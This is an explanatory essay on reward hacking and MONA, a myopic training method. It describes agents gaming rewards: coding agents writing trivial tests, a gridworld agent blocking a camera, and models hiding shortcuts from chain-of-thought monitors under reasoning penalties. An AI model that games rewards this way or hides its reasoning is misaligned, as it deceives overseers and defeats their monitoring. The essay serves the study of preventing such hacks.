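When designers correct a reward, the agent keeps the behavior it learned from the old one. An algorithm with a critic also has to relearn its value estimates, which still predict the old rewards. GRPO has no critic, so the corrected reward starts to change the agent's behavior immediately, provided the group of rollouts includes some better behavior.

Suppose an agent has learned to ask a question instead of making an edit in 99% of risky cases, and the designers now penalize unnecessary questions. A group of eight rollouts contains no edit 92% of the time. All eight then receive the same penalty, so the agent learns nothing from them. The longer an exploit goes unnoticed, the rarer the right behavior becomes and the more rollouts the agent needs to relearn it. Designers can instead go back to a version of the agent saved before the exploit became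 common, but they lose whatever else it has learned since.

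## Does judging each step on its own make an agent safer?

Designers can correct a wrong reward only if they notice what the agent is doing. Some researchers expect future agents to find plans that people can't follow, so people might not notice anything wrong. These researchers want to train agents in a way that gives them no incentive to learn such plans.

The argument that judging each step on its own makes an agent safer has two premises. The first is that people are better at judging a step they understand than a distant result. The second is that if training reinforces each action only for its own immediate reward, which is called myopic optimization, an action that sets up a later hack is not reinforced by the reward that hack earns. If both premises hold, an overseer who checks single steps can prevent harmful plans without recognizing them.

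### Trusting the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organization Ought, made an early case for supervising a system's process rather than its results, and credited most of the ideas to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. For some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, there are no results to train on, so people can judge only the process.

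Where results do exist, an agent can make them look better than they are. They argue that a capable enough system will eventually tamper with a sensor if that takes less effort than doing the work. They propose dividing a long task into parts that make sense separately. To find out whether iron supplements help, for example, a system could search for studies, check whether each was a randomized trial, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. A person can check each of these parts.

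Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on its final result can almost always improve any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that a process-based system would reject changes that made its parts harder to understand, but one reader replied that owners under pressure to improve results would have little reason to build in such a rule. A reader of Ought's post also suggested that people's limited time might be better spent specifying the outcome more carefully.

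The first premise also holds only for steps that the judge understands, which these objections leave out. Agents have exploited many learned step scorers, so a step may score well and still be bad.

### Why step rewards are not enough

Suppose a coding agent writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 0.1 if the tests are correct, plus the fraction of them that the program passes. With thorough tests, the program passes six and the agent earns 0.7. With trivial tests, the program passes all ten and the agent earns 1.1.

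The tests earn the same step reward in both cases, but ordinary training also credits writing the tests with the rewards that follow, so it reinforces trivial tests. A stricter score for the tests would help only if the designers had already realized that trivial tests were a problem.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this *multi-step reward hacking* in *MONA* (2025). The agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are each necessary but not sufficient for that return. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user. The researchers consider multi-step hacking harder to detect because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and long plans can lead to situations people have never seen.

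### How MONA works

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected return. MONA drops the later rewards from that sum and adds an overseer's judgement of the action:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a\big(r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\big)$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ is the reward the task gives for the action itself. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. For instance, when an agent that books trips checks the user's calendar, the immediate reward is 0, but the overseer might give an approval of 0.3 because the check could prevent a clash. The agent gets the 0.3 whether or not it finds a clash, and gets no further credit if the trip goes well.

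TAMER had already used myopic training on people's judgements, ignoring future reward. MONA adds the requirement that the judgement must not depend on what the action actually led to. Farquhar and colleagues note that this rules out several automatic ways of producing step rewards, including counting successful continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does. MONA is otherwise easy to add to existing training code. A program splits each rollout into single steps, adds the approval to each reward and runs the usual algorithm.

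### What the agent has an incentive to control

A theorem in *MONA* makes the second premise precise. It uses a causal diagram with arrows from each action to the state it produces, and from that state to its reward and to the next state. An earlier result about such diagrams shows that an agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective.

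In ordinary training, all later rewards count, so the paths from an action to those rewards run through every later state, and the agent has an incentive to control those states. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for the current action count. No path to either runs through later states or rewards, so the agent has no incentive to control them. In the coding example, the reward for the later program no longer reinforces writing trivial tests.

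The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action, for example by making a harmful action look useful. MONA therefore replaces the problem of multi-step hacking with that of judging single steps correctly, which it does not solve.

Training an agent to consider only one step at a time can still produce far-sighted behavior. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy, just as a perfect potential lets an agent train with a discount factor of 0. If the approval equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best action as if the expert will take over afterwards. It can therefore do better than an agent that only imitates the expert.

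### Tests that are too easy

Farquhar and colleagues tried the coding task on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer who writes incorrect solutions, so that training could improve its performance. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method.

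The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. A fixed language model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and this score had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether writing the tests got credit for the program's reward.

After about 500 training updates, the ordinary agent was hacking the reward strongly. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting made the code eight characters shorter, which saved 0.016 in penalties. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent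 had seen.

Both agents tried trivial tests during training, so the difference came from what training reinforced. However, the approval in this experiment did not reward thorough tests either. The MONA agent's tests probably stayed reasonable because the model already tended to write reasonable tests and training did not discourage it. Simple tests are also easier to get right, so with much more training, the correctness score alone might have led the agent to write them, which would be a single-step hack.

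A similar experiment on reviewing loan applications also produced a multi-step hack under ordinary training and none under MONA.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The agent receives 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. An intended solution that takes 8 moves would therefore earn 0.92, while a hack that takes 20 moves would earn 1.80.

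The approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. The researchers trained neural networks with PPO and averaged ten runs for each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released:

| Behavior | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera to push in both boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
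| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

MONA's incentives work even on an agent that already knows the hack. When the researchers started training from a policy that always hacked, MONA removed the hack and taught the intended behavior in about as many updates as it needed from scratch. MONA therefore does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

They also varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of moves whose rewards count towards an action. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the approval was inaccurate, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all, but even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. A designer could therefore use a longer horizon to give up less performance, but would have to guess how many steps the shortest hack takes.

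These results confirm that the incentives work as the theorem predicts. They are weaker evidence that people could supply the approval, because the researchers computed it from a policy that already solved the task as intended.

Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored ways of coordinating, including hints in their messages, but ended up bidding up to their limits under both ordinary training and MONA. Because no multi-step hack emerged, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA helps when several agents cooperate.

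### Approval that depends on results

Another version of the loan experiment replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result. After the agent's first step, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the quality of the copy's decision was used as the approval for that step. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later behavior, but it learned to steer the frozen copy, and the multi-step hack came back.

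Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on results, from safest to least safe:

| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Forecast of how the overseer would finish the task | Allows only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Forecast of the step's usefulness if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the step |
| Forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
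| Result when the overseer finishes the task | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Actual result | The same as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. Except for the frozen copy, they based the ranking on arguments rather than tests.

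The restriction rules out step rewards that have worked well for agents, such as GiGPO, iStar and success visitation matching. Credit based on how rollouts ended doesn't reward empty activity, but it also rewards any early step that helped a hack succeed. Credit based on an overseer's forecast doesn't reward a set-up whose purpose the overseer can't see, but an agent may be able to earn it with steps that only look useful.

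The two concerns conflict in Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot, which became more honest when its feedback came after a simulated purchase. A false claim about a product is a single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent. Farquhar and colleagues reply that feedback based on results encourages multi-step hacks, and that for future superhuman systems it will be safer to combine forecasts with other methods of catching bad single steps. Each team has shown that the other's kind of feedback can fail, using a task designed to expose that failure. Neither has compared the two on a task where both kinds of hack are possible.

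### What MONA gives up

Even in the coding task, the agent could still hack a single step by writing a program that recognizes each of its tests and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers advise making steps small enough to evaluate accurately, and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in any one of them. This can be restrictive for language-model agents, because a single turn may contain a whole program.

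MONA also keeps agents from learning good plans that nobody foresees. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go the reward for winning is exactly right, so MONA would only have made the program weaker. When the reward may be wrong, a plan that baffles people could be a discovery or a way to exploit the reward, and MONA gives up such discoveries to prevent the exploits.

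Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behavior. If preparing a hack earns approval for other reasons, a myopic agent can prepare it by accident and carry it out once the payoff is close. In 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo also objected that a network trained myopically may still learn to pursue goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a model might hack in ways its training never encouraged. They think a model is much less likely to find a hack by accident than by optimizing for it, but they can't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks.

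They did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems. They thought those agents were too weak, and the stakes of their uses too low, to justify the loss of performance, and advised more monitoring instead. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. This advice depends on how capable agents are and what people use them for, so it needs regular review.

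### Learning the approval

No real overseer has the exact value function that the grid experiment used. Heath tested approval from trained models instead. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behavior, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the difference was the agent's reward. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

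This is weak evidence about safety because the agent trained for only 1,536 moves, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole is unlikely to get in two. Most settings were also run only once. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task as intended, or it might learn to hack it.

The design also weakens MONA's main advantage, which is that the overseer doesn't need to know what a hack looks like. To train a classifier that recognizes hacks, someone has to provide labeled examples of them. A better test would train the approval only on people's forecasts of which moves are useful and then run the agent for the full million moves.

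### Scoring written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each line seems like a natural step to judge. But developers also read this reasoning to find out what a model is doing. *CoT Monitoring* (CoT stands for chain of thought), a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a language model was much better at catching reward hacking in coding tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

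Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline in open discussion. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

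Such a penalty can backfire. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.4, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut in the reasoning reduces the reward by 0.7. Taking the shortcut openly then earns 0.3, less than an honest attempt, but taking it without mentioning it still earns 1. The agent therefore gets the most reward by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning.

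Limiting credit to single steps would not stop an agent from leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. The omission avoids the penalty immediately, so it is a single-step hack, and the answer still earns its own reward.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents make it harder to tell how well aligned current models are, because bad behavior may look unintentional when the reasoning no longer reveals the intention. Later models that learn from this reasoning could partly inherit the problem. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on reading the reasoning.

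In the blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi concludes from this kind of result that developers should train only on the final output, and never on the method or on whatever they use to detect misbehavior. Taken literally, this rule forbids process supervision of reasoning, which the case for judging steps depends on.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if developers decide before training what each piece of text is for. Scoring the steps of a published proof makes sense because readers need every line to be correct. Scoring tool calls, edits and tests also makes sense, because an overseer can check what they do without relying on the model's description. Scoring is less suitable for reasoning that developers read to learn the model's intentions, because training on those scores encourages the model to write whatever scores well.

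A designer who wants to stop an agent from deleting files should penalize the deletion, not the sentence in which the agent plans it. This does not fully protect the reasoning, because the same network produces both the reasoning and the actions, and training on actions could still change how the model describes its plans. Farquhar and colleagues warn that developers who do use a monitor's verdict as a reward should not also credit the text the monitor reads with rewards from later steps, unless they are willing to tolerate reasoning in a hidden code.
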